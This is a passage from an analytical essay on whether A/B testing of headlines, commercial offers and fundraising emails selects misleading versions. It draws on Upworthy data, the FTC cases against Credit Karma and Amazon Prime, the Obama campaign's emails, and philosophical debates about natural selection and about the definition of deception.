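Molina and colleagues came closest to answering this because they asked people how deceptive each headline seemed. In the first experiment, perceived deception did not track clicks. Lists seemed the most deceptive and drew the second most clicks. Headlines with "should" or "must" seemed almost as honest as plain ones and drew the fewest clicks.

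But people gave these ratings before they saw any article, so they could report only their suspicions, and a headline that deceives its readers doesn't make them suspicious. In the second experiment, participants then read an article and rated its credibility and quality, but the researchers did not ask them whether the article matched what the headline had led them to expect.

Experiments can measure such beliefs. Molina and colleagues describe an older one by Tannenbaum, who gave three groups the same report of a trial under different headlines. One headline suggested that the accused was guilty, one suggested innocence, and one was neutral. People who saw the headline suggesting guilt were more likely to think the accused was guilty.

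A study of Upworthy's tests could use a similar method. One group of readers would see only a headline and write down what they expected to find. Raters who did not know the click counts would then compare those expectations with the article or video and decide whether the headline had misled. The researchers would check within each test whether the misleading headlines had drawn more clicks. They would need to find the original articles and videos, because the archive preserves only fragments of them.

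The result is hard to guess. A false promise can make a dull story sound exciting, which should help a headline win. But it can also put off readers who have learned to distrust such promises, or be less interesting than the truth.

### Can anyone predict the winner?

The search view rests partly on the claim that people cannot tell in advance which headline will win. Surveys by Ye and colleagues support this less firmly than they first appear to. Undergraduates at a large public university picked the more successful headline of a pair 45.2 percent of the time in one survey and 51.6 percent in another. The paper reports neither figure as significantly different from 50 percent, though the first looks low for a survey with 3,809 responses. Students who read the news every day did no better than the rest.

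The students, however, were told that there were no right or wrong answers and were asked which headline they found more attractive, so the survey measured their own taste. People trying to predict what Upworthy's visitors would click on might have done better.

Professional writers may have the same difficulty if they rely on taste. When Shulman and colleagues asked members of the public and professional writers, including journalists, to choose among headlines, only the public preferred simple ones.

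Software that has learned from earlier tests does much better. Jung and An trained a small language model on Upworthy tests from before October 2014, then had it predict the results of later ones. From each test, they used the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in clicks. The trained model picked the better headline 86.5 percent of the time. Before this training, it was right 53.7 percent of the time and tended to favour headlines phrased as questions, which reduce clicks. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, reached 72.1 percent without special training.

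These results qualify the idea that only a test can reveal the winner. When the difference is large, the winner is mostly predictable, but the best predictions draw on thousands of earlier tests. An Upworthy curator in 2013 had neither the prediction software nor the records of most of those tests.

Picking the top headline from a whole test is harder, and the best version of the trained model did so 47 percent of the time. Even a perfect judge of headlines would score well below 100 percent, because chance often determines which of several similar headlines finishes first.

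### How noisy is a single test?

The median Upworthy test had 14,342 views, 201 clicks and four variants, according to Ottaviani and colleagues. In such a test, each variant gets about 3,600 views and 50 clicks. Chance typically moves a count of 50 by about 7, its square root, so each click-through rate has a relative error of about 14 percent.

The error in a comparison between two variants is larger, about 20 percent, because both counts are uncertain. A headline that is 20 percent better than its rival will still lose about one time in six. A headline that is 2.3 percent better, only because it has one more negative word, will win only about 55 percent of the time.

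Suppose that all four headlines are equally good and would each get 50 clicks on average. By chance alone, the highest count will average about 57 and the lowest about 43, so an editor would see a winner with about a third more clicks than the last-place headline.

Upworthy's procedure offered little protection against headlines winning by chance. Matias and colleagues report that the company did not calculate in advance how many visitors a test needed. Editors also chose when to stop, and anyone who stops a test when one headline is ahead will sometimes stop during a lucky run. The dashboard's "significance" figure compared a headline with earlier ones on the same pages of the site, not with its rivals in the test, and the engineers kept changing the formula.

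More visitors would reduce this error, but not any error caused by the audience changing after the test. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied the front page of Yahoo, which tested headlines during the first hour after publication and then showed everyone the winner. The winners' click-through rates in that hour differed from their later rates by 12 percent on average. Some of this difference may be due to chance, and some to different readers or an ageing story. Yahoo had stopped showing the losing headlines by then, so the data cannot show how often a loser would have overtaken the winner.

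With so much noise, one famous case of a misleading headline that won its test is almost no evidence that misleading headlines win in general. Averaging over many tests solves this problem. Researchers would need about 250 pairs of one misleading and one non-misleading headline to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5 percent advantage for misleading headlines at the usual 5 percent significance level. An advantage of 2.3 percent would require about 1,200 pairs. Both figures assume that headlines for the same story differ in real appeal by about as much as chance moves their scores. The archive has some 25,000 tests from outside the faulty period, so it could probably supply enough pairs unless misleading headlines were very rare.

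## Have misleading commercial offers won tests, and did the companies know?

Upworthy's archive records how its headlines scored but very little about what the staff believed when they picked a winner. Legal cases can provide that evidence, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can obtain internal memos, emails and test results when it investigates a company, and some of these become public. In two FTC cases, a company compared a clearer offer with a less clear one, saw that the less clear one performed better, and used it. Much of the evidence is allegation, because both companies settled before any court had decided whether the wording misled people.

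### Credit Karma and the word "pre-approved"

Credit Karma is an American company whose website and app let members monitor their credit. It also advertises other companies' credit cards to them. According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, from at least February 2018 to April 2021 the company told members they were "pre-approved" for some of these cards. One email had the subject line "You're pre-approved for this Amex Card" and a link marked "Apply now".

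The card companies had not approved these people. One company said it did not preapprove, prequalify or preselect anyone for offers through Credit Karma. For many of the offers, the companies turned down almost a third of the members who applied. Each application also led to a "hard inquiry", a credit check that in many cases lowered the refused applicant's credit score.

Credit Karma ran A/B tests comparing the claim that a member was "pre-approved" with claims about the member's odds of approval. "Pre-approved" drew more clicks than "Excellent" odds. The size of the increase is redacted in the public complaint, which also doesn't include the dates of the tests or the number of people in them. Credit Karma may have adopted "pre-approved" because of the tests, or it may already have been using the claim when it ran them.

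Somebody at the company presumably wrote both claims, though the complaint names no one. The test measured clicks, which, as at Upworthy, came before anyone could be disappointed. Counting approved applications instead might not have changed the winner. Suppose "Excellent odds" brings in 100 applicants and "pre-approved" brings in 120, and the card company refuses 30 percent of each group. "Pre-approved" still wins, with 84 approvals to 70, but it also produces six more refusals.

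The test may have compared a false claim with an optimistic one. If card companies refused almost a third of applicants, the word "excellent" in the losing claim was a generous description of the odds, although the FTC did not challenge it.

### What Credit Karma knew

The FTC alleges that Credit Karma knew the claim gave people false certainty and used it deliberately. It cites several internal documents that support different parts of the allegation.

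In one document, someone at the company attributed the higher click rate to the "certainty" that "pre-approved" gives people. But the word "false" is the FTC's. On the quoted words alone, a marketer could have thought the claim gave well-qualified members reassurance they deserved.

Most of the evidence that the company knew its offers misled members comes from customer service. In its training materials, the company told staff to expect questions from people who had been declined for a "pre-approved" card. One support agent conceded to an exasperated customer, "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that."

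The emails also show that the company knew approval was uncertain. One stated below the "Apply now" button that 90 percent of pre-approved applicants got the card, a figure the FTC also calls false or unsubstantiated. A footnote more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link added that the offer did not guarantee approval.

Credit Karma's staff collectively knew that the promise of certainty drew clicks and that card companies often broke it. The complaint does not show that the people who ran the tests had read the training materials, or whether the tests or the materials came first. It is therefore stronger evidence that the company kept using a misleading claim after it could have known the claim was misleading than that it set out to find one.

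The FTC made its order final in January 2023. Credit Karma had to pay $3 million, intended for people who had wasted time on applications, and stop making misleading claims about approval or the odds of approval. For five years it must also create records of any user research on the subject, including A/B tests, and keep each record for five years. The FTC wanted these records to help prevent future "dark patterns", its term for designs that trick people into acting in a company's interest. Credit Karma publicly disputed the allegations, and in the settlement it neither admitted nor denied them.

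### Amazon Prime and the cost of clarity

Amazon was already using the disputed design when it tested clearer replacements, and the results counted against the replacements. In its amended complaint in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2023), the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent in Prime, its subscription for fast delivery, video and other services.

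Many shoppers had to pass a page about Prime before they could finish an order. In 2018 the page had a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a Prime membership that renewed automatically at a monthly charge after any free trial. Anyone who didn't want Prime had to find a much less prominent link, and the price and renewal terms were in small print.

According to the complaint, Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers. It judged a separate design group partly by how many customer "frustrations" the group eliminated. That group had been studying mistaken sign-ups since 2016, and its researchers pressed the Prime department for a clearer page. The FTC describes four rounds of this argument:

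| Year | Clearer design | Effect on sign-ups | Amazon's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Button reading "Start your 30-day FREE trial", link reading "No Thanks", price and renewal terms outside the fine print; tested on a small group of US shoppers | Fell | Dropped the changes |
| 2019 | Proposals to make declining easier, including a button instead of a link | Internal memo predicted a short-term fall | Vetoed any change that would reduce enrolment |
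| 2020 | "No thanks" button, visible price, and an enrolment button that mentioned Prime or a free trial; introduced in the US in September | Fell | Decided in December to restore the earlier design |
| 2021 | Further standards proposed by a group working on clarity | Managers expected a fall, citing earlier experiments | Made some changes after pressure from regulators |

The FTC's summary goes further than its detailed account. In the summary, the FTC alleges that Amazon experimented with clarity four times, and that each time subscriptions fell and executives undid the changes. The detailed account supports all of this only for 2018 and 2020. For 2019, the FTC describes a veto but no new test, and in 2021 Amazon eventually made changes.

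Business Insider, like the FTC, reported that clearer language led to fewer sign-ups when Amazon tested it. Its article, *How Amazon tricked people into Prime memberships*, draws on internal documents.

### What the lost sign-ups meant

A fall in sign-ups does not prove that the old page misled everyone the new page lost. Some shoppers may have understood the old page but joined without thinking much about the price. A more visible price could put them off, and a prominent "No thanks" button makes it easier for anyone with mild doubts to refuse. The sign-up count alone is not enough to distinguish these people from those who would have joined by accident.

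Amazon had other evidence about accidental sign-ups. It surveyed people who cancelled between November 2018 and February 2019, and some said they had never meant to join. In September 2020 it estimated how many subscribers were "unaware" that they had subscribed. Both results are redacted in the public complaint, as is the size of the fall in sign-ups, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of that fall came from fewer people joining by mistake.

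Executives nevertheless discussed the results as a trade-off. The main question at a September 2018 meeting was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The following June, according to the FTC, senior vice president Russell Grandinetti told the Prime department to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups". At the same meeting, Neil Lindsay, who then ran Prime, raised the "scary" idea, as he called it, of making Prime as easy to decline as to join.

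The people who objected to the page had learned about the problem from customers, not from the tests. Researchers had read complaints, watched people shop and asked former members why they left. The 2018 test measured what it would cost to fix the problem.

In a 2020 memo, staff in the Prime department called the company's approach to clarity "short sighted" because experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members, with the existing page as the baseline. In a hypothetical case where the old page produces 100 sign-ups and 20 are accidental, a clearer page that loses only those 20 would show a 20 percent drop in sign-ups.

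According to another internal document from that year, managers always ranked projects to improve clarity too low to go ahead, because those projects would "right size" the membership to "intentional and genuine members". The Prime department's target therefore rewarded keeping accidental members, even if nobody had designed the page to enroll people by accident.

In September 2020 Amazon introduced a clearer page, with Lindsay's initial support. By November it was clear that the page would make the Prime department miss its financial goals. Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, the vice president for Prime, then made the return to the old design permanent, according to the FTC. In January 2021 Ghani wrote to Lindsay that the withdrawn changes were close to the "minimum bar" for what they wanted to improve, but had a "significant negative impact".

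### Leaving Prime

The FTC made a similar allegation about cancellation. Amazon internally called its online cancellation process "Iliad" and measured the process's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. That metric also doesn't distinguish customers who reconsidered from those who gave up or wrongly believed they had finished cancelling.

In its 2025 ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington described the process for cancelling Prime. A member who clicked "End Membership" still had to confirm the decision on three more pages. The FTC produced evidence that many people who entered the process without completing it used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. This suggests that at least some of them had not been won back by a reminder of what Prime offered. Amazon countered with evidence that customers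 could easily find, understand and complete the process.

B&T's *Amazon Prime Called Out For Its Dodgy Subscription Cancellation Process*, summarizing documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that cancellations fell 14 percent after the project began in 2017. This is one of the few public effect sizes, but it compares cancellations before and after the change, so other changes in Prime or its members could account for part of the fall.

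Designers developed simpler versions of the cancellation process, but the FTC alleges that the executives did not adopt them. Amazon made some changes later, under pressure from regulators. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, it changed a button's label from "Cancel My Benefits" to "Continue to Cancel", since clicking it did not cancel anything. American customers got the new label in October 2022 and a shorter, two-page process in March 2023. Neither the complaint nor the ruling gives a test result for these clearer versions, so the evidence that clearer designs lost in testing is much stronger for Prime's sign-up process than for its cancellation process.

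### What the court found

On September 17, 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by collecting customers' billing details before showing them Prime's terms. The act covers subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels.

That finding concerned the order of the pages and did not settle whether the wording and layout that had performed better in tests misled anyone. Chun left a jury to decide whether Amazon had disclosed the terms clearly, whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple.

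The judge ruled that the executives Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable if Amazon was, because they had authority over the process and had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems. He cited evidence that Lindsay knew changes to the enrolment button reduced the number of people signed up without their consent. He left it to the jury to decide whether Grandinetti, whose role was less direct, would also be liable.

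In Amazon's favor, several employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined unintentionally, and all three executives testified that they did not believe the process was deceptive. An expert for Amazon argued that the design made shoppers more likely to notice the terms.

The jury never decided between these accounts, because Amazon settled for $2.5 billion two days after opening arguments began on September 23. The FTC said the settlement consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Amazon also agreed to show Prime's terms clearly and to provide a clear button for declining, which may no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". These requirements resemble the design that Amazon introduced in September 2020 and then withdrew.

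Neither Amazon nor its executives admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that they "have always followed the law" (*Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*).

### A fundraising email that nobody predicted

Political campaigns test their appeals in much the same way, and one well-documented example involves less foresight. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign employed about 20 people to write emails. *The Science Behind Those Obama Campaign E-Mails*, Joshua Green's article in Bloomberg Businessweek that year, describes their method. The campaign tried as many as 18 versions of an email on small groups of subscribers, then sent the one that raised the most money to millions of others.

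A June 2012 campaign email with the subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 other versions and raised more than $2.6 million. The campaign projected from the test results that the weakest subject line would have raised about $400,000. The test group was small, so luck probably accounts for some of the gap.

Whether the winner was misleading depends on which spending readers thought it meant. The email warned that Obama would be the first president in modern times to be outspent in a re-election campaign if things continued as they were. His own campaign went on to spend far more than that of his opponent, Mitt Romney, so a donor who thought only of the two campaigns would have had the wrong idea. A donor who thought of all the money would have been roughly right, because Romney's side spent slightly more when party and outside groups were included.

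The staff bet on which versions would win, and Amelia Showalter, who ran the campaign's digital analytics, told Green that they were very bad at it. The staff who wrote "I will be outspent" knew what it said, but they could not reliably predict that it would raise the most money. They also could not tell from the test why it had. Donors might have given because they feared losing, even if they understood the spending figures correctly. To find out, the campaign would have had to ask donors what they believed about the spending and compare the donations of those who were right with those who were wrong.

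The case shows that a team can select a powerful appeal without understanding its power. It is much weaker evidence that the appeal deceived people, because the claim was partly true and no regulator or court examined it.

### Why investigations mostly find knowing conduct

The Credit Karma and Amazon cases became public through a process that favours cases with evidence that the company understood why a misleading version won. They may therefore not show how often companies understand this.

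A company can violate US consumer law by deceiving customers unintentionally, but some of the consequences depend on knowledge. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington explained that executives are personally liable for a company's deception only if they took part in it or had authority to control it, and also knew about it, were recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided learning it. The civil penalties that the FTC sought from Amazon likewise required proof that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful.

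Investigators also have reasons to look for evidence that a company knew its claims were misleading, even when the law does not require such proof. The FTC's only charge against Credit Karma was that the company's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and it could have made that charge without mentioning the A/B tests. It included them because they made the conduct look deliberate, and it repeated the point in later letters to members of the public.

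The available documents add to the imbalance. Amazon's researchers studied confused customers and wrote memos about what they found. A company that counted only sign-ups, and never asked customers what they thought they were signing up for, would have no such memos to hand over, even if its customers were just as confused.

The resulting distortion could be large. In an invented example, 100 companies have each run a test that selected a misleading offer. Ten know the offer is misleading, and 90 have not noticed. If the FTC brings cases against five of the ten and one of the 90, five of the six cases will involve knowing conduct, even though most of the companies did not know. The true proportion of companies that know could be quite different, and enforcement records could look much the same if most did.

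Researchers would need a sample of tests chosen without regard to complaints or legal action to estimate how common unnoticed selection is. They would have to check what customers understood after seeing each version, and ask the people who ran the test why they thought the winner had worked. Credit Karma's order will preserve some records of this kind, but only from one company, which knows the FTC can ask to see them.

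## Does the test find the deception or only pick it?

The Obama campaign's email "I will be outspent" existed because someone on the writing staff thought of it. The campaign sent it to millions of subscribers, rather than one of 17 other versions, because it won the test. The writer's idea doesn't explain why subscribers got this version, since the other versions had writers too, and the test result doesn't explain where the words came from.

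When a misleading headline wins a test, people who hold the reporting view usually ask where it came from, and they point out that somebody wrote it. People who hold the search view usually ask why readers see that headline when the same story had honest ones. Both could be right, but they disagree about whether the results of past tests can be part of why somebody writes the next misleading headline.

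### The same dispute in biology

Philosophers of biology have argued about a very similar pair of questions for about forty years. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober concluded that natural selection does not explain why a particular organism has the traits it has. In his view, selection can explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes instead of other, short-necked ones, but explaining why one particular giraffe has a long neck requires knowing which genes it inherited and how it grew.

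Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, defends this position, which philosophers call the Negative View, with an example. Rose strongly prefers partners with blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but it does not explain why Thom, her current partner, has them. Thom's eyes were blue before he met Rose, and they would still be blue if she had preferred brown.

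A single A/B test is like Rose's choice of partners. Every headline exists before the first visitor arrives, and the test doesn't change any of them. A misleading headline that wins would have been just as misleading if it had come last. Sober's critics could accept this too. As Witteveen describes them, they think natural selection can explain more than Rose's kind of selection because it involves the birth of new organisms.

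However, "the headline" is ambiguous in the same way as "Rose's partner". It can mean a particular string of words or whatever stands at the top of the story. We can explain why a particular string of words misleads by referring to its author and the facts of the story, but an explanation of why the story has a misleading headline when an accurate draft was available has to include the procedure that chose between the drafts.

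In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng attributes much of the biological dispute to this sort of misunderstanding. Sober's critics want to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait, while his defenders want to explain only why it has that trait rather than another. Cheng considers both questions legitimate.

But Cheng also argues that the Negative View, correctly understood, is still false as a universal claim. One of Cheng's counterexamples is horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism picks up genes from an organism that is not its parent. Something similar can happen to a headline. Upworthy's editors could adjust the variants after a disappointing result and start a new test. Suppose an editor takes a phrase from the leading headline and puts it into a weaker draft, where it happens to be false. The test result then partly explains why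 that particular draft misleads, even though a person typed the phrase.

Organisms usually get their genes from their parents, so for them the argument depends on what counts as the same organism. Sober reasoned that if selection had favoured short necks, today's giraffes would never have existed, and other giraffes would be in their place. So selection for short necks could not have given *this* giraffe a short neck. The argument assumes that an organism could not have had different parents. Several critics have objected that a scientific question should not depend on such a metaphysical assumption.

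Helgeson (2015) replies in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* that the critics need an assumption too. Anyone who claims that the same giraffe would have had a shorter neck must be able to say what makes it the same giraffe. In ordinary life we rely on continuity over time. A runner who says "I might have finished the race if I had trained harder" means the person who existed before the training began. Continuity doesn't help when the two histories separate before the organism is born, as they do in any evolutionary example spanning more than one generation.

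We can set this problem aside for headlines, because readers have an interest in whether next month's headlines will be of a misleading kind, not in whether one of them could have been the same headline with different words. The two camps largely agree about kinds. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, rejects Sober's argument but points out that its supporters can still accept that selection explains why a type of trait arises in a population. They deny only that selection explains why a given individual has it.

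### Would the misleading version have won anyway?

Birch's own objection to Sober is useful for judging real tests. Sober's argument relies on the rule that selection is irrelevant to why an organism has one trait and not another if the organism would still not have had the other trait under different selection.

Birch shows that this rule breaks down when there are two obstacles and either would be enough to prevent the outcome. A traveller fails to get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Removing either obstacle would still leave the other to stop the journey, so the rule counts both as irrelevant, even though together they fully explain why the traveller didn't arrive.

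The same situation can arise in a newsroom when an editor's favorite headline is misleading and also gets the most clicks in a test. The editor would have published it on instinct without the test, and the test result would have led to the same choice if the editor had had no preference. Applied strictly, the rule would count neither the editor's taste nor the test as a cause.

Birch prefers Michael Strevens's procedure, which is to construct the most plausible story in which the other outcome happened and then list what had to be different. For the honest headline to appear, the editor's taste and the test result both had to be different, so both belong in the explanation. Witteveen replies that Birch has misunderstood what counts as an answer to a question of the form "why this and not that?" Whatever the right answer is for organisms, it would be strange to conclude that nothing in this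 newsroom explains its choice of headline.

The Amazon Prime sign-up page is a real case of this kind. Amazon was already using the disputed page when it tested a clearer one in 2018, so the test cannot explain where the page came from. Amazon might have kept the page even without a test. But the clearer page would have been most likely to survive if sign-ups had not fallen. The test result therefore helps explain why the old page stayed, even if it was not the only reason.

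### Cumulative selection

Karen Neander replied to Sober in papers published in 1988 and 1995. She took Sober to be treating selection as a sieve, which can remove things but never make them. She argued that cumulative selection, which happens again and again, has a creative role because it changes which new variants are likely to arise. Once a useful trait has spread, most organisms carry it, so the next useful mutation will probably occur in an organism that already has that trait. A complex trait that would almost never appear all at once can then appear in stages.

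Denis Walsh objected that Neander had misrepresented what the debate was about. Helgeson, who quotes the objection, agrees with Neander that the sieve is a poor picture of selection but does not think Sober's reasoning relies on it. So Neander's point about new variants may be correct without refuting Sober.

Upworthy's headline about Selena Gomez and Justin Bieber in the House of Representatives combined celebrity names, a question and a false presupposition. Suppose, for illustration, that a draft has a 1 in 10 chance of containing each of these, independently of the others. A writer who produces 75 unrelated drafts then has only a 7 percent chance of writing at least one that combines all three.

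Now suppose the writer again produces 75 drafts, but in three rounds of 25. The first round starts from a plain headline, and each later round starts from the previous winner. Every draft has a 1 in 10 chance of adding the next ingredient. The chance that the final winner has all three ingredients is 80 percent.

This only works if each ingredient attracts clicks by itself and the test is accurate enough to detect the improvement. Phrasing a headline as a question tended to reduce clicks at Upworthy. If a question helped only when combined with a false presupposition, a headline with the celebrities and the question would lose to one with the celebrities alone, and the writer would never reach the combination this way.

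Unlike mutations, which are no more likely to occur because they would be useful, writers can think ahead. A writer who expects the three-part headline to win can write it on the first day, without any intermediate winners. The writer then found the deception, and the test only confirmed that it was popular. A writer can also notice that the winners are becoming less accurate and refuse to continue.

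How well writers can predict a winner depends partly on how many past results they have studied. Obama's staff guessed badly, while software trained on thousands of Upworthy tests could usually identify a clear winner. A writer who draws on a hundred earlier results still makes the prediction, but uses knowledge that came from testing. Defenders of the reporting view can therefore say that a person wrote the headline, but not that the tests played no part in its creation.

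### Is deception inevitable?

Lauren Willis makes a much bolder claim in *Deception by Design*, a 2020 law review article. Willis argues that business materials "will inevitably engage in deception" when deceiving consumers is profitable, algorithms design the materials, and those algorithms optimize only for profit.

Willis is thinking of systems that produce thousands of versions of an advertisement or website and match them to particular people at particular moments. With so many versions, "inevitably" is almost literally true. If only 1 in 1,000 possible versions misleads and a system tries 10,000 versions chosen independently, the chance that none misleads is about 1 in 22,000. If the misleading versions also earn the most, the system will find and keep them.

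Small pools written by people don't meet the second condition. Suppose that 5 percent of a newsroom's drafts are misleading and that the drafts are independent. A test with four variants then has a 19 percent chance of including at least one misleading headline. In the other 81 percent of tests, no misleading headline can win, however profitable it would be. With 25 drafts the chance rises to 72 percent, but more than a quarter of tests would still have only honest drafts.

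Almost any publisher that runs enough headlines will eventually mislead someone, even without testing. If 1 percent of drafts mislead, a publisher that picks one draft at random for each of 100 stories has a 63 percent chance of publishing at least one misleading headline. A publisher that runs 100 tests of four variants has a 98 percent chance of entering at least one misleading headline in a test. Someone could use that figure to defend "inevitably", but testing is to blame only if misleading headlines win more often than they would be picked at random.

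The third condition can also fail, as it did whenever Upworthy's editors overrode the score. An organization that rejects false headlines before testing them is not optimizing only for clicks, though it may come close if it checks carelessly.

Willis's claim is more convincing for commercial offers, because their designers can draw on many deceptive techniques. *Dark Patterns Past Present and Future* (Narayanan, 2020) traces manipulative interface design to three trends that go back decades: deceptive practices in shops, research on "nudging" people's choices, and growth hacking, the practice of making rapid changes to a product to gain more users. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (Dickinson, 2024) describes techniques such as countdown timers for sales that never end and false warnings that only a few items remain in stock. It also gives older examples, such as a nineteenth-century seller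 who mixed sand into cotton to make the bales heavier. People didn't need A/B tests to invent these techniques, and when designers draw on them to write variants, at least some of the variants are likely to be misleading.

In a footnote, Dickinson makes the more modest claim that mechanized testing for "effective" designs can produce misleading ones if nobody considers why they are effective. His example, Credit Karma, fits this claim badly because someone there did consider why "pre-approved" drew more clicks, and the company may have been using the claim before it ran the tests. The Obama email is a better example of people using a winner without knowing why it won, though it may not have misled anyone.

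### When writers copy the winners

Dickinson points out that a company can change its website's layout with a few lines of code, so it can repeat its tests until it has the most effective design. A shop would have to move its shelves for each new layout. He adds that software can run the whole process and even design the variants. Headline writers can't work as fast, but they can read the results and imitate whatever won.

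Suppose that 5 percent of writers' first drafts mislead, so the odds are 1 to 19. After each test, the writers copy the winners so faithfully that their next drafts mislead as often as the last winners did. If each round of testing and copying doubles the odds, the share grows as follows:

| Rounds | Odds that a variant misleads | Share that mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 10% |
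| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 19 | 98% |

The doubling is an assumption, but it does not require a very large advantage. In the earlier worked example, with an advantage of one standard deviation, a single four-variant test raised the share from 20 to 38 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

Five rounds of four variants use 20 variants in total. If an editor instead tested 20 of the original drafts at once, and misleading headlines had the same advantage of one standard deviation, a misleading headline would win only about 20 percent of the time. Even if misleading headlines always beat honest ones, one would win only 64 percent of these tests, because the other 36 percent would contain only honest drafts. Repeated copying does not have this limit, because it changes what the writers submit.

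The misleading share stays much lower when writers copy winners only some of the time. Suppose that writers imitate recent winners in half of their drafts and write the other half as they always did, with 5 percent of that half misleading. If testing still doubles the odds, the misleading share levels off at about 17 percent in the pool and about 29 percent among winners. It never gets near 98 percent because the drafts written the old way are still mostly honest.

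Readers can also reverse the trend, because writers who copy winning headlines will copy accurate ones just as readily when those win. By 2014, plainly descriptive headlines were starting to beat curiosity-gap headlines at Upworthy. If the odds that a headline is misleading double in each of three rounds, then halve in each of the next two because readers have become suspicious, the misleading share rises from 5 to 30 percent and falls back to 10.

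Copying can introduce misleading headlines even when no misleading headline has ever won, because whether a headline misleads depends on the story as well as the words. For example, a headline might promise an astonishing ending to a video that really has one, and win its test. The writer may simply learn that such promises do well, and make the same promise about the next video, which ends dully. A single test can't produce a misleading winner from a pool without misleading headlines, but over several rounds copying can add one to the pool, and it may then win.

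Journalists seem to learn from test results. *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2019) draws on interviews about testing in American newsrooms, which may try as many as a dozen headlines for one article. It reports that testing algorithms are changing how newsrooms organize their work and write headlines. This is evidence that results influence later drafts, but finding out whether those drafts mislead more often would require comparing them with their articles.

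Newsrooms can learn from tests that other newsrooms ran. Taboola's *How Gannett's Innovative Headline Testing Benefits Local Audiences* describes how Gannett, an American newspaper company, shares test results among its papers. Staff prepare presentations on trends and best practices for colleagues in their own newsroom and elsewhere. Some of Gannett's smaller papers have too few readers to run useful tests, so they rely on results from larger sites such as USA Today. A Gannett manager says journalists across the country have had headline-writing training that draws on this work.

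Taboola sells the testing product and has an interest in making it look influential, but the arrangement it describes makes sense for a company with hundreds of papers. An editor at a small paper could truthfully say that nobody had tested a headline, even though its style came from dozens of tests at other papers. If that style tends to mislead, examining only the small paper's procedures would not reveal why it became common there.

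Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled a similar process among scientists in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their simulation, laboratories investigate hypotheses, most of which are false. A laboratory that puts less effort into each study can complete more studies but gets more false positives, which are results that appear to confirm a false hypothesis. Positive results are easier to publish than negative ones. New laboratories are most likely to copy the methods of those that publish most, with small random changes.

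In the model, average effort declines over time and false findings make up a growing share of what laboratories publish, even though no laboratory cheats or decides to be careless. When Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories repeat one another's studies and penalized any laboratory whose results did not replicate, the decline slowed but did not stop.

Publications play the same role in this model as clicks do in a newsroom, since both are easy to count but don't measure accuracy. The model therefore supports the search view's claim that honest people can produce more and more misleading work by imitating success. But it assumes that careless research yields more publications, just as the doubling example assumes that misleading headlines get more clicks. Real scientists and journalists, unlike the simulated laboratories, can also see what is happening and object.

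Whether the test finds the deception or only picks it therefore depends on how often people test and what they do with the results. A single test of drafts that people wrote only picks it. The test may show that a misleading headline is the most popular, which can surprise even its author, but the headline already existed. When writers repeatedly copy winners and misleading headlines keep winning, it is fair to say that the whole process finds deception. People still write every misleading headline, but they write the later ones partly because earlier ones won, and some of those might never have occurred to anyone at the start.

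Researchers could check whether this happened at Upworthy, because its archive also preserves drafts that never ran in a test. Combining these with the tested variants would recover much of what the curators wrote before the software chose among it. If the curators' drafts became more misleading between 2013 and 2015, the pool the software chose from had changed. New staff or new instructions could also have caused such a change, so the researchers would need to check whether writers had adopted the particular devices that had recently won.

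## Is anyone deceiving, and who is responsible?

Suppose a gym chain tests four versions of an online offer, and "Join for $1" gets the most sign-ups. The small print explains that the dollar pays for the first week, but many readers assume it pays for a month. Nobody at the company has noticed this misunderstanding. The copywriter thought the line was catchy, the analyst compared sign-ups for the four versions, and the manager approved the one with the most.

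The offer is misleading, because it leaves ordinary readers with a false belief that matters to their choice. Whether anyone has deceived them depends on whether deception requires intent, which philosophers dispute.

### Deception with intent

In the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. By this definition nobody at the gym has deceived anyone, because the copywriter never thought about what period of time readers would have in mind. Many philosophers use "mislead" more broadly, for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

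A copywriter who had counted on the misunderstanding would be a deceiver, even though the line is literally true. People can deceive with a true statement if they mean it to imply something false.

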